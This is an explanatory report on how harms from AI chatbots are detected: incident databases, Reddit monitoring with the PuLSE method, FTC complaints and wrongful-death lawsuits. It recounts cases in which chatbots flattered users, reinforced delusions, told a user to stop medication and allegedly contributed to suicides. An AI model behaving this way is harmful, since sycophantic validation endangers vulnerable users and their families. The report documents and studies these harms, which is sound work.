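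The entry's text, which the page labels as AI-generated, also goes further than the study did. The stated reason for the classification is that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The Danish team had said the doctors' notes they studied were not evidence of cause. The reference to suicides may come from legal actions that the entry also mentions. Anyone who counts such entries as confirmed harms is relying on software to interpret a news story about a study of doctors' notes.

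### Testing news counts against mandatory crash reports

Nobody knows the true number of chatbot delusions, so a news-based count of them can't be checked. Self-driving cars offer a better test of news-based counts, because California requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles every year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared those reports with the AI Incident Database. Their co-author Sean McGregor introduced the database in 2021, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

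They wanted to know whether incident data could place a harm in one of six phases, an idea they adapted from the management of epidemics. The phases are meant to guide the response. A rare harm might need only monitoring, for example, while one that is expanding rapidly would justify an immediate investigation. For each month, a set of rules picked a phase from the level of risk and its recent trend:

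| Phase | Meaning | Months, self-driving incidents, 2014–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident | 73 |
| Rare occurrence | Sporadic incidents at a very low rate | 0 |
| Rapid expansion, unmitigated | Incidents growing faster than use | 16 |
| Endemic, unmitigated | A steady, high rate | 13 |
| Endemic, mitigated | A lower rate and less severe harm | 26 |
| Rare, mitigated | Infrequent, mild incidents under effective control | 0 |

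The zeros are a side effect of sparse data. The database averaged 0.6 self-driving incidents a month, so a single incident was above average and the rules could never classify it as rare. A month without incidents counted as "no evidenced occurrence", even years after the first deaths.

The method makes up to three corrections before it assigns a phase. One is for reporting delay, because counts for recent months are too low when the press has not yet reported some of the incidents. If only a fifth of a month's incidents are normally reported by the end of that month, three known incidents become an estimated 15. For self-driving cars, the mean delay between an incident and its report was 170 days. The median was much shorter, at about 17 days according to the curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to the delays, because a minority of very late reports raises the mean.

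To correct for exposure, they divided incidents by autonomous miles. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database held 39 incidents and companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. The monthly count stayed flat and the rate per mile fell, though the decline could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.27$). The rate is unreliable because some of the 39 incidents happened outside California, while the mileage covers only California.

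The correction for media attention uses Google searches to measure publicity and estimates how many incidents that publicity alone would predict. Abraham and colleagues applied it only to deepfakes because they judged that bursts of coverage about self-driving cars were too short to bias the data for long.

The news-based data still did not closely track the collisions reported to the state. The correlation between the database's monthly incidents and the reported collisions was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation to no more than 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

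The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.153 - 0.097}{1 - 0.097} \approx 0.06$$

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and this value is barely better than chance. The researchers say the comparison covered 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.

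Much of the disagreement comes from the 46 of 85 months in which the database had no self-driving incidents. The state's data never fell into the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, so the two could not match in those months. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance. When there are news reports, they may therefore contain a little information about the phase.

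Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the incident database, however, the average level of risk was higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because the press covered the story heavily. The difference was not statistically significant, but the database alone gave no sign that most of the danger from Cruise's cars had gone.

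The comparison is somewhat unfair to journalism, because state law requires companies to report minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. The database's self-driving category also includes things that aren't collisions, such as a navigation app that sent drivers towards wildfires and allegations that Tesla misrepresented its software. Counts of serious crashes might have matched better, but the database's severity ratings would not help much in identifying them, because they are based on a judgment of national security impact. Neither the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 nor the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 has the highest rating.

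Abraham and colleagues think experts who read the reports could do better than a formula. They removed the Tesla cases, since a human was supposed to be supervising those cars, and used the remaining reports to identify Waymo's arrival in California, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's exit in 2023. This is a sensible use of the database, but it tracks how much driving there was. To infer risk from this, they had to assume that companies do not make their cars more dangerous over time, which is one of the things surveillance is supposed to check. They also read the reports themselves, and a panel that had never seen the California data would be a stronger test.

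### Deepfakes, with GitHub stars as the denominator

Deepfakes are fake images, video or audio of real people, and nobody has to report how many they make. Abraham and colleagues therefore had no official figures to check the database's 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 against. They estimated exposure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can "star" a project, which is roughly like bookmarking it. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved each star's weight every two years, assuming that old tools fall out of use.

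After that adjustment and the one for publicity, risk rises in March 2022 and stays high for the remaining 43 months. The raw count did not surge until 2023. Abraham and colleagues conclude that deepfake harm has become endemic. They contrast it with harm from self-driving cars. Uber suspended its tests within nine days of the 2018 death, but nobody can withdraw software that anonymous users have already copied thousands of times.

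Stars are a poor measure of use compared with miles driven. Someone can star a tool and never run it, people who use commercial apps add no stars, and a single fraudster can produce thousands of fakes. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest level in the study, but stars had risen so much that a more detailed version of the analysis put risk close to its historical average. Either deepfakes had become less harmful per user, or the number of stars had grown faster than actual use. Abraham and colleagues don't say which. Their main result held when they changed how quickly stars lose weight, but every version relied on the same stars.

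The adjustments can also create effects that are hard to find in the raw data. The paper credits a TikTok policy of August 2020 with a significant fall in risk. The database was then recording only 0.2 or 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so six months would normally bring one or two, and the monthly average rose slightly after June 2020. Correcting for publicity may also remove some of the real harm from the results, because people search for "deepfake" partly when one has just hurt somebody, as they did after the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024.

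Under the paper's own six-phase rules, the years since March 2022 count as "endemic and mitigated". Abraham and colleagues instead labelled them "endemic and unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the harm at scale. The case for calling deepfakes a lasting problem is good, but it depends more on that judgment and on the raw count than on the adjusted curve.

### What becomes news

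Journalists are more likely to cover a harm that is severe or strange. A man who thinks he is the messiah makes a better story than the UCSF patient who asks ChatGPT about her aches 20 times a day, although her problem may be more common. Coverage could also fall while a harm grows, because the first few people who believed that a chatbot had made them a prophet were news, but the hundredth probably won't be.

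Language and place also affect which cases are collected. *Rolling Stone*, the *Times* and the *Journal* are American, and the search terms that Frances and Ramos list, such as "AI therapy incidents", are English. The Danish patients entered the OECD monitor only because the press covered a study about them. Someone who became ill in Aarhus and was not in a study would have needed separate press coverage to be included.

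Like published case reports, these files over-represent people who have recovered, such as Brooks and Small, who can share their chats and sit through interviews. People who still believe what the chatbot told them have no reason to join a support group for delusions, and users who have died can appear only if their families find the conversations.

Publicity leads more people to report cases, as James's route to Human Line shows, and this stimulated reporting is hard to separate from a real increase. Publicity might also cause harm. The host of the KQED podcast suggested that an online audience can push people further into their delusions, and Klee said that users rush to share conversations that seem earth-shattering to them. If so, some of the increase in cases after a viral story would be new harm caused by the coverage.

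Incident databases can influence news coverage as well as collect it. Early in 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post describing deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues recount this as a warning, because the "study" was the blog post, an informal piece based largely on earlier news reports.

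Still, California's collision data is good because officials decided in advance that collisions mattered and wrote a rule for reporting them. In early 2025 no reporting form covered a husband who came to believe he was a prophet after talking to a chatbot. Klee could write about him without a case definition. The host of KQED's podcast later sorted users with such spiritual delusions into those who believed they had reached enlightenment, those who thought they were the messiah and those who believed that only they knew the apocalypse was coming. A handful of detailed cases can be enough to discover this kind of harm, so a source that fails to track monthly collisions may still find it. Østergaard had predicted the harm in 2023 using hypothetical patients, while Klee spoke to the families of people who had experienced it.

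## Users' public posts and formal complaints

Reporters and the Human Line Project found many of their cases on Reddit, where the people involved had already described what was happening to them. Someone reading the forums systematically might have noticed a pattern before journalists did. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) examines past posts to see whether this was possible.

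### Three years of posts

The team collected 137,154 posts written by 89,346 people between December 1, 2022, and November 30, 2025, on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum that opened the day after ChatGPT's launch. The team left out very short posts, posts with fewer than two comments, and deleted posts, so the data would not include someone who recovered from a delusion and deleted their posts. About half of each day's posts came from people who had never posted there before, so a small group of regulars did not drive the results.

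The software found topics in the posts without being given any in advance. It converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes each text with a few recurring features, then identified 128 topics and linked each post to up to four of them. A language model named the topics and determined which posts belonged to each. Dai and colleagues discarded 42 topics that were too vague, too rare, or about images and product releases.

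Many of the remaining 86 topics show ChatGPT becoming ordinary. Posts about programming fell from 5.0% of the total in January 2023 to 1.6% in November 2025, presumably because people no longer thought getting help with code was worth posting about. Over the same period, posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0%, while posts about feeling attached to it rose from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. These two topics are largely separate, since only 364 posts mention both, out of 2,253 about therapy and 2,926 about attachment.

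Both trends turn upwards at the release of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. That date is approximate, because the method let a trend change direction only on the dates of twelve major OpenAI releases. The nearest other dates allowed were January 10 and July 30, 2024. OpenAI also introduced a memory feature in April 2024, and if that had caused the upturn, the method would probably still have dated it to the GPT-4o release. The researchers say they are not making a formal causal claim.

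A topic's share can also rise because people post less about everything else. The forum would have had to lose about three quarters of its posts for that alone to raise therapy posts from 0.7% to 3.0%. The team found that overall volume did not follow any of the trends they report.

The posts cannot show how many people use ChatGPT as a therapist, because Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and people post about what feels new or upsetting. Chatterji and colleagues found that only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, 30% of the posts complaining about the change (406 of 1,332) involved emotional support or attachment. Dai and colleagues take the gap between these percentages as evidence of how much these uses matter to people. The gap probably reflects how strongly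 users feel more than how many there are, because someone who has lost a companion has more reason to post than someone who gets worse help with spreadsheet formulas.

### How PuLSE raises an alert

The upturn in May 2024 is easy to see with three years of data. To find out when an observer could have seen it at the time, the team designed a monitoring method called PuLSE (Public and Longitudinal Signals for Evaluation) and ran it on the old posts in the order in which they appeared:

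1. The software learns 64 topics from the first 16 weeks of posts, up to March 23, 2023.
2. Every day it checks whether those topics still describe the new posts well. When the error has clearly risen more than 5% above its original level, the software learns a new set of topics from all the posts so far. It did this in September 2023, April 2024 and April 2025.
3. A person chooses which topics to watch.
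4. The software calculates each chosen topic's average share of posts up to that day and keeps it as the baseline.
5. Every day it tests whether the topic's share has grown by more than 5% relative to the baseline, and it sends an alert when the evidence is strong enough.

Daily testing creates the same false-alarm problem that the vaccine analysts faced. They solved it by using a higher threshold, but this required them to decide in advance how long to keep watching. PuLSE uses an anytime-valid test, which limits the chance of a false alarm no matter how long it runs.

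The test works like a gambler who bets every day that the topic has grown. She starts with \$1. If $x_t$ is the topic's share of posts on day $t$ and $b$ is the baseline, her money changes to

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\bigl(1 + \lambda_t(x_t - 1.05\,b)\bigr)$$

where $\lambda_t$, the size of her bet, lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier days. She gains on days when the share is more than 5% above the baseline and loses on the others. If the topic has not grown by more than 5%, the bets are fair at best, and she can't expect to make money.

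Suppose 1,000 such gamblers start with \$1 each and stop on reaching \$10. The bets don't increase their combined \$1,000 on average, so on average at most 100 of them can reach \$10. Each gambler's chance of reaching it is therefore at most 10%. Counting the money every evening doesn't change that chance, so an analyst can check the data every day and send an alert when a gambler's total reaches \$10.

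With several topics, the analyst has to divide the 10% among them. The gambler must then reach \$30 on each topic if there are three, and \$640 on each if there are 64. Because winnings compound, the delay grows more slowly than the threshold. Suppose a topic's share of posts jumps from a baseline of 10% to 15.5% and stays there. A gambler who bets the maximum gains 5% a day, reaching \$10 after 48 days, \$30 after 70 and \$640 after 133.

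The guarantee applies only to the list of topics since the analyst last changed it, and only to whether the share of posts has grown. If a popular television programme about AI therapists doubled the number of posts on the subject for several months, an alert would be correct by this standard even if nobody had changed how they used ChatGPT.

### Was an alert possible in October 2024?

Dai and colleagues report that PuLSE could have raised an alert about therapy on October 29, 2024, about five and a half months after GPT-4o's release and six months before OpenAI withdrew its overly agreeable update. That date depends on which set of topics the analyst used and how many topics she was watching:

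| Topics learned in | Topic watched | Alert when watching 1 topic | 3 topics | 64 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Using ChatGPT as a therapist | None | None | None |
| September 2023 | Medical and psychological advice | Dec. 19, 2024 | Feb. 19, 2025 | May 30, 2025 |
| April 2024 | Emotional reliance on AI as therapist or confidant | Oct. 20, 2024 | Oct. 29, 2024 | Dec. 17, 2024 |
| April 2024 | Spirituality and metaphysics | Mar. 8, 2025 | Apr. 11, 2025 | May 29, 2025 |

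The October 29 date depends on someone having chosen therapy in April 2024 as one of only three topics to watch. The researchers chose it by hand, knowing what happened later. An analyst without that knowledge could have watched all 64 topics and received the alert on December 17, so hindsight accounts for about seven weeks of the lead. December 17 is still more than four months before the rollback.

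However, an analyst watching every topic would have received many other alerts. Two topics grew faster than therapy over the three years: posts about the chatbot making things up ("hallucinations") grew about eightfold, and posts about information leaking between chats grew almost sixfold. PuLSE does not rank topics by danger, so somebody would have had to decide that therapy deserved attention.

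The earliest set of topics never produced an alert, although one was about using ChatGPT as a therapist. The researchers think it described later posts about therapy too poorly. An analyst who followed the whole procedure would not have been affected, because PuLSE had replaced that set twice by April 2024. But the second replacement came less than six weeks before GPT-4o. If the forum's language had changed a little more slowly, the analyst would still have been using the September 2023 topics and might have waited until 2025 for an alert.

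A larger problem is that the October alert was about people's use of ChatGPT, not harm from it. One in five posts about therapy also included a personal story of ChatGPT's positive impact, compared with fewer than one in fifty posts overall. An official who read the posts behind the alert would have found many grateful users. The alert could still have justified an investigation, since it showed that people in distress were starting to rely on a product nobody had tested as a treatment. But the official would not have learned from it that some users were becoming deluded.

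The topic closest to the "spiritual fantasies" in *Rolling Stone* is spirituality and metaphysics. An analyst watching three topics would have received an alert for it on April 11, 2025, only a few weeks before the article, while one watching all 64 would have received it on May 29, after the article. PuLSE would have detected the delusions themselves little or no sooner than a reporter reading Reddit.

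OpenAI had identified the risk before the alert, which also qualifies the claim that the alert came months before the company publicly acknowledged the effect. OpenAI's August 2024 technical report on GPT-4o contained about 300 words on users becoming emotionally reliant on the model. *The Washington Post* covered AI therapy on October 25, four days before the alert. The alert would still have given outsiders evidence that this kind of use was growing.

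Following up an alert would also have taken little work. The forum averaged about two therapy posts a day, so one person could have read them all and noted any that described a hospital stay, lost sleep or a frightened family. Dai and colleagues now run a public website that updates their analysis every day.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

A person who files a formal complaint is at least alleging that something went wrong. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, stores complaints about businesses in its Consumer Sentinel database. It does not publish the individual texts as they arrive, so journalists used freedom of information requests to obtain complaints about chatbots.

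Gizmodo's *This Was Trauma by Simulation*, published soon after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, reports that the FTC had received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in the previous year. That is about one complaint for every 7.5 million weekly users, although most complaints to the FTC come from Americans. Many of the complaints were about ordinary consumer problems, such as subscriptions that were hard to cancel. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven FTC complaints alleging that chatbots caused or amplified delusions and paranoia.

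In March 2025 a woman in Utah complained to the FTC on behalf of her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was telling him not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. She went to the FTC because she could not find a phone number for OpenAI. In April a Virginia resident in their early sixties reported that they had been awake for more than 24 hours in fear of assassination, after weeks in which ChatGPT described murder investigations and surveillance as real. Another April complaint, from Washington State, describes 71 exchanges over 57 minutes in which the chatbot assured the user that they were not hallucinating, then said its earlier assurances might have been hallucinations.

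By the end of April 2025, the FTC had at least three reports in which ChatGPT appeared to reinforce or unsettle someone's beliefs about reality. Drug safety staff might have treated three such reports about a drug as a possible signal. The FTC received the first report more than a month before *Rolling Stone*'s article, but the public didn't learn of it until Gizmodo published it, about five months after the FTC received it.

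According to a spokesperson in FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the FTC does not respond to each complaint but uses them to direct its investigations and to warn consumers about trends in fraud. She did not say whether the agency was using the complaints to investigate any AI company. The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companions in September 2025. *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (Meador, 2025) begins its account of the reasons with the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 over harms to consumers. It is unclear whether the complaints contributed to either decision.

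The complaints to the FTC would be hard to use as evidence without further investigation. The agency removed names before releasing the texts, so reporters could not check the accounts with the people involved or ask for medical records. A few complaints also cite the chatbot's own statements as evidence against it. In one of the roughly 200 complaints about AI companies that FedScoop (2025) obtained, the writer says that three versions of ChatGPT "independently confirmed" that OpenAI had stolen the writer's ideas. The Washington complaint is presented as "testimony from within the system itself", which suggests that ChatGPT may have helped write it. An investigator would want the original chat to separate what happened from what the chatbot later said about it.

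The complaints reveal a harm that a search for delusions would miss. One person told the FTC that after OpenAI abruptly removed GPT-4o, they shook uncontrollably and could eat only soup, and that their psychiatrist had to adjust their medication. This complaint is consistent with the protests on r/ChatGPT that same month. Withdrawing a chatbot that harms some users can hurt others who depend on it, so a surveillance system would need to keep collecting reports after a company fixes the original fault.

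### Turning reports into evidence

Jessica Dai, who led the Reddit study, is also the lead author of the proposal for aggregated individual reporting, with Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Benjamin Recht and Irene Chen. Under this proposal, each product would have an administrator who receives the reports and commits to acting if certain patterns appear. For ChatGPT, the people affected could include users' families, such as the mother in Utah.

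A complaint system can collect reports for years without combining them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to reply. Academics have found troubling trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from the database. Incident databases combine reports, but they cover so many products and kinds of event that the totals are of little use for assessing any one system.

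They contrast this with two projects that each gathered data about one question. FairFare collects information on what ride-hailing drivers earn, and its statistics helped drivers organise and influenced legislation. In 2020 and 2021, the Mozilla Foundation used a browser extension to collect reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching. It found that YouTube's recommendations were responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who did not speak English were worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm.

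If OpenAI administered the reporting system, it could compare reports with its own records and replace a faulty model the same day, but it could also define the problem too narrowly or ignore the results. A charity could apply pressure through the press or the courts, but it would know almost nothing beyond what people reported. A customer of the developer can sometimes do better than either. Dai has also studied a hospital's system for collecting doctors' reports about an AI tool that writes up appointments. The hospital doesn't own the tool, but it can tell the developer about repeated errors and change how its staff use it.

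### Finding the applicants a lending algorithm harms

A person who is refused a loan usually can't tell whether the bank's algorithm treats similar people differently. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025), Dai, Paula Gradu, Raji and Recht propose combining people's reports to find out. Their work was partly motivated by the heart inflammation that some COVID-19 vaccines caused, mainly in young men. They argue that analysts could have identified the affected group sooner by testing reports in the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) by age and sex.

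In the lending version, applicants who think a bank treated them unfairly submit a report with their demographic details. The administrator compares each group's share of the reports with its share of all applicants, using the same kind of betting test as PuLSE.

In an invented example, financially healthy Black applicants make up 10% of all applicants to a bank. The administrator requires good evidence that they send more than 15% of the reports before an alert is raised. The gambler again starts with \$1. With a constant bet size of 0.5, each report from the group multiplies her money by 1.425, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.925. If exactly 15% of reports come from the group, her money stays the same on average.

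Suppose the algorithm wrongly refuses these applicants three times as often as everyone else, and all victims are equally likely to report it. The group will then send 25% of the reports, and the gambler will typically reach \$10 after about 77 reports. If the administrator is testing 20 groups at once, the gambler must reach \$200 for each one, which takes about 176 reports.

Unequal willingness to report can spoil this calculation. If a group makes up a share $p$ of applicants, suffers harm $h$ times as often as the others and is $r$ times as likely to report it, its expected share of the reports is

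$$\frac{p\,h\,r}{p\,h\,r + (1-p)}$$

The administrator observes only the combined effect of $h$ and $r$. A group that suffers no extra harm but is three times as likely to complain also sends 25% of the reports, so the test will wrongly flag the bank. If a group suffers twice the harm but is half as likely to complain, it sends 10% of the reports, the same as its share of applicants, and the test will probably never raise an alert.

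The proposed remedy is to state in advance how much reporting rates could plausibly differ and to set the threshold to allow for that difference. The 15% threshold protects the bank as long as the group is no more than about 1.6 times as likely to report as everyone else. A higher threshold would guard against larger differences but would also hide more real discrimination. The administrator cannot derive the right limit on the difference mathematically and needs outside evidence, for example from asking a random sample of refused applicants whether they had sent a report.

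The administrator also needs to know what share of all applicants belong to the group, which the bank may know but a charity may not. Both problems are worse for chatbots, because there is no public count of ChatGPT users who are prone to psychosis, and users who still believe their delusions are unlikely to report them.

As of June 2026, Dai and colleagues knew of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Americans can complain to the FTC, but the agency uses its complaint database mainly to find lawbreaking and fraud. The r/ChatGPT website tracks changes in what people post, but it doesn't survey them about sleep, missed medication or hospital stays.

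## Lawsuits as a source of evidence

Outsiders who read complaints to the FTC don't see names, medical records or the original chats. A lawsuit identifies the people involved, at least to the court, and the company has to answer it. Each side can also use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, to demand documents and data and to question witnesses under oath. Psychiatrists, reporters and support groups can't compel an AI company to provide evidence this way.

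But discovery starts only after somebody has sued, so the complaint that opens a case mostly contains information the plaintiff already had. A company's internal records come out much later, if at all.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a Florida boy, began using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide on February 28, 2024, aged 14. On October 22, 2024, 237 days later, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in federal court. The two law firms that brought the case had begun investigating chatbot harms in July 2024, after more than half of that time had passed, according to a petition attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The firms describe Garcia's suit as the first in the country to blame an AI company for a wrongful death.

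Character.AI expressed its condolences and announced new protections for minors. In court it argued that the constitutional right to free speech covered the chatbot's output. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* notes. In November 2025, 21 months after Sewell's death, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

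The companies settled with Garcia and several other families in January 2026 and did not disclose the terms. A trial would have tested the evidence in public. Garcia told a Senate hearing in September 2025 that she had not been allowed to see her son's last messages because Character.AI claimed they were confidential trade secrets.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, according to the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*. His parents allege that he first told it about suicidal thoughts that December. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. Legal Reader reports that his parents found his account and printed more than 3,000 pages of conversations. They sued OpenAI on August 26.

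The family's lawyers could use the logs to count things that a psychiatrist's notes would not contain. Fortune (2025) reports that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. OpenAI's systems also identified 377 messages as self-harm content. If that count is right, OpenAI's software could recognise the danger while Adam was alive, though this does not show that any employee saw the messages.

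OpenAI's answer on November 25 added facts that the parents' complaint did not emphasise. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. Adam had also told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it.

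Both sides' counts can be correct, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line a hundred times and still say harmful things in between. But someone who read only the complaint would not have known about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts, which matter a great deal in judging cause. A lawsuit can draw a detailed reply from an opponent who has read the same chats, which news stories and forum posts rarely do.

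| | Garcia | Raine |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the chatbot | April 2023 | September 2024 |
| Death | February 28, 2024 | April 11, 2025 |
| Lawsuit | October 22, 2024 | August 26, 2025 |
| Days from death to lawsuit | 237 | 137 |
| Next major step | Judge lets most claims proceed, May 21, 2025 | OpenAI denies causing the death, November 25, 2025 |
| Days from lawsuit to that step | 211 | 91 |
| Position in December 2026 | Settled | Pending |

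The Raine lawsuit quickly reached people who could act on it. The FTC opened its inquiry into AI companions 16 days after the filing. Adam's father gave *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025) to a Senate subcommittee after 21 days, and OpenAI introduced parental controls after 34. The company may have been working on those controls already. Still, the FTC had been receiving complaints about ChatGPT and delusions since March, and they had led to no visible action.

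### The later wave

Seven more people or families sued OpenAI on November 6, 2025. They included Allan Brooks, the Human Line Project's first employee, and Jacob Irwin, whom *The Wall Street Journal* had profiled in July. Four of the seven cases concerned suicides, according to *Fortune*. The plaintiffs claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

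In February 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 12 cases, including Raine's, so that one judge could manage them. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13, perhaps because the plaintiffs had listed another case that the judge declined to include. By December 1 the number had grown to 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The cases are pending before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield it from the stricter liability rules for products. Even if Schulman agrees, the families' negligence claims would still raise the question of what the company knew.

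The rise from 12 cases to 33 partly reflects how quickly lawyers could prepare cases they already had, so it is not evidence that the harm nearly tripled. The law firms behind the November suits told the court that month that they were already investigating dozens of other potential claims. Around the time of the coordination order, OpenAI reported that plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file a number of new cases.

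State governments also sued OpenAI in 2026. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, according to a report linked from CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on October 14. They accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) connects the suits to Meta's recent $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

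OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued are Republicans. By comparison, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023.

These eight suits overlap too much to count as independent findings. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found long identical passages in them, and the states share the same lawyers. Counting private suits can also overstate the number of incidents. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026, families filed seven suits, as Michigan Public reported, and more followed in September. A murder-suicide in Connecticut led to one case in state court and another in federal court, which a judge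 allowed to continue (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Counting a class action as one suit can instead understate the number of people affected. One filed on October 13 over children's data has three named plaintiffs but could cover a very large number of children.

The lag also depends on how visible the harm is. The Tumbler Ridge families sued 78 days after the attack. Police and reporters had been investigating since that day, and OpenAI had acknowledged that it did not alert the police about the attacker, according to Edelson PC (2026), the law firm representing the families. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, and his father sued almost six months later. The family had no information for three of those months, while the Lebanese security forces examined his devices.

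### What discovery can reveal

The plaintiffs in the first eight coordinated cases expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and collect terabytes of records. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that lawyers will ask for safety evaluations, internal messages and records of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These would help answer questions that searches of hospital records cannot, such as whether OpenAI tested how GPT-4o behaved in conversations lasting weeks, and what the testers told their managers.

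This evidence has been slow to arrive. The coordination order of February 3, 2026, paused the cases and barred motions to compel discovery until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported coordination, but the Raines, who had the oldest case, had opposed it. Judge Schulman did not approve the plaintiffs' leadership team until August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), almost a year after the Raines sued. Coordination saves witnesses from answering the same questions 33 times, but it made the most advanced case wait for the others.

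Many of the allegations about what OpenAI knew did not come from discovery. The Raines' amended complaint, for example, compares successive versions of the rules OpenAI published for its models. In 2022 the rules called for ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but by May 2024 they directed it to keep the conversation going and offer support. Anyone could have made this comparison, but nobody did so prominently until the lawsuit. The change has an innocent explanation, since an abrupt refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected.

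OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports a more serious claim by the Tumbler Ridge families, who allege that OpenAI's public relations officials overrode its safety team's recommendation to refer the attacker's account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes their description of its decisions. Sworn testimony and dated messages could show who is right.

Other lawsuits have already produced evidence of this kind:

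- New Mexico's attorney general obtained internal messages from Meta, which became public in January 2026. They show that in early 2024 child-safety staff objected to letting minors use AI companions capable of romantic conversations. Meta accused the state of choosing the messages selectively. The public read the warnings about two years after employees wrote them.
- After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019 involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, the company said it could not find key data from the car. An expert working for the victims' side recovered the data from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent it to Tesla shortly after the crash. In 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible.
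- In the copyright litigation over ChatGPT, a judge ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over tens of millions of chat logs and an executive's personal journal, according to Law360's *Authors Guild et al v. OpenAI Inc. et al*.

The copyright logs are much larger than the sample of about a million messages in Chatterji and colleagues' study of ChatGPT use. In principle, psychiatrists could search them for signs of delusion and calculate how often those signs occur. But the newspapers and authors asked for the logs to look for copied text, and courts normally restrict the use of confidential evidence to the case that produced it. Most people whose conversations are in the logs also never agreed to let anyone study their mental health.

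Liability can give companies a reason to monitor conversations less closely. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the attacker was planning (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence is harder to make when a company's own software has flagged an account. A company that monitors conversations for danger creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, so courts could discourage monitoring unless they also penalise companies for failing to monitor.

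### Which harms reach a court

Five of the first eight cases concerned a death. In the Danish record search, only six of 38 patients had suicidality or self-harm as their main problem. Lawyers in such lawsuits usually earn a share of the damages, and preparing a case takes expert witnesses and years of work. A user who loses three weeks to a delusion and recovers has a much weaker claim for compensation than a family whose child has died.

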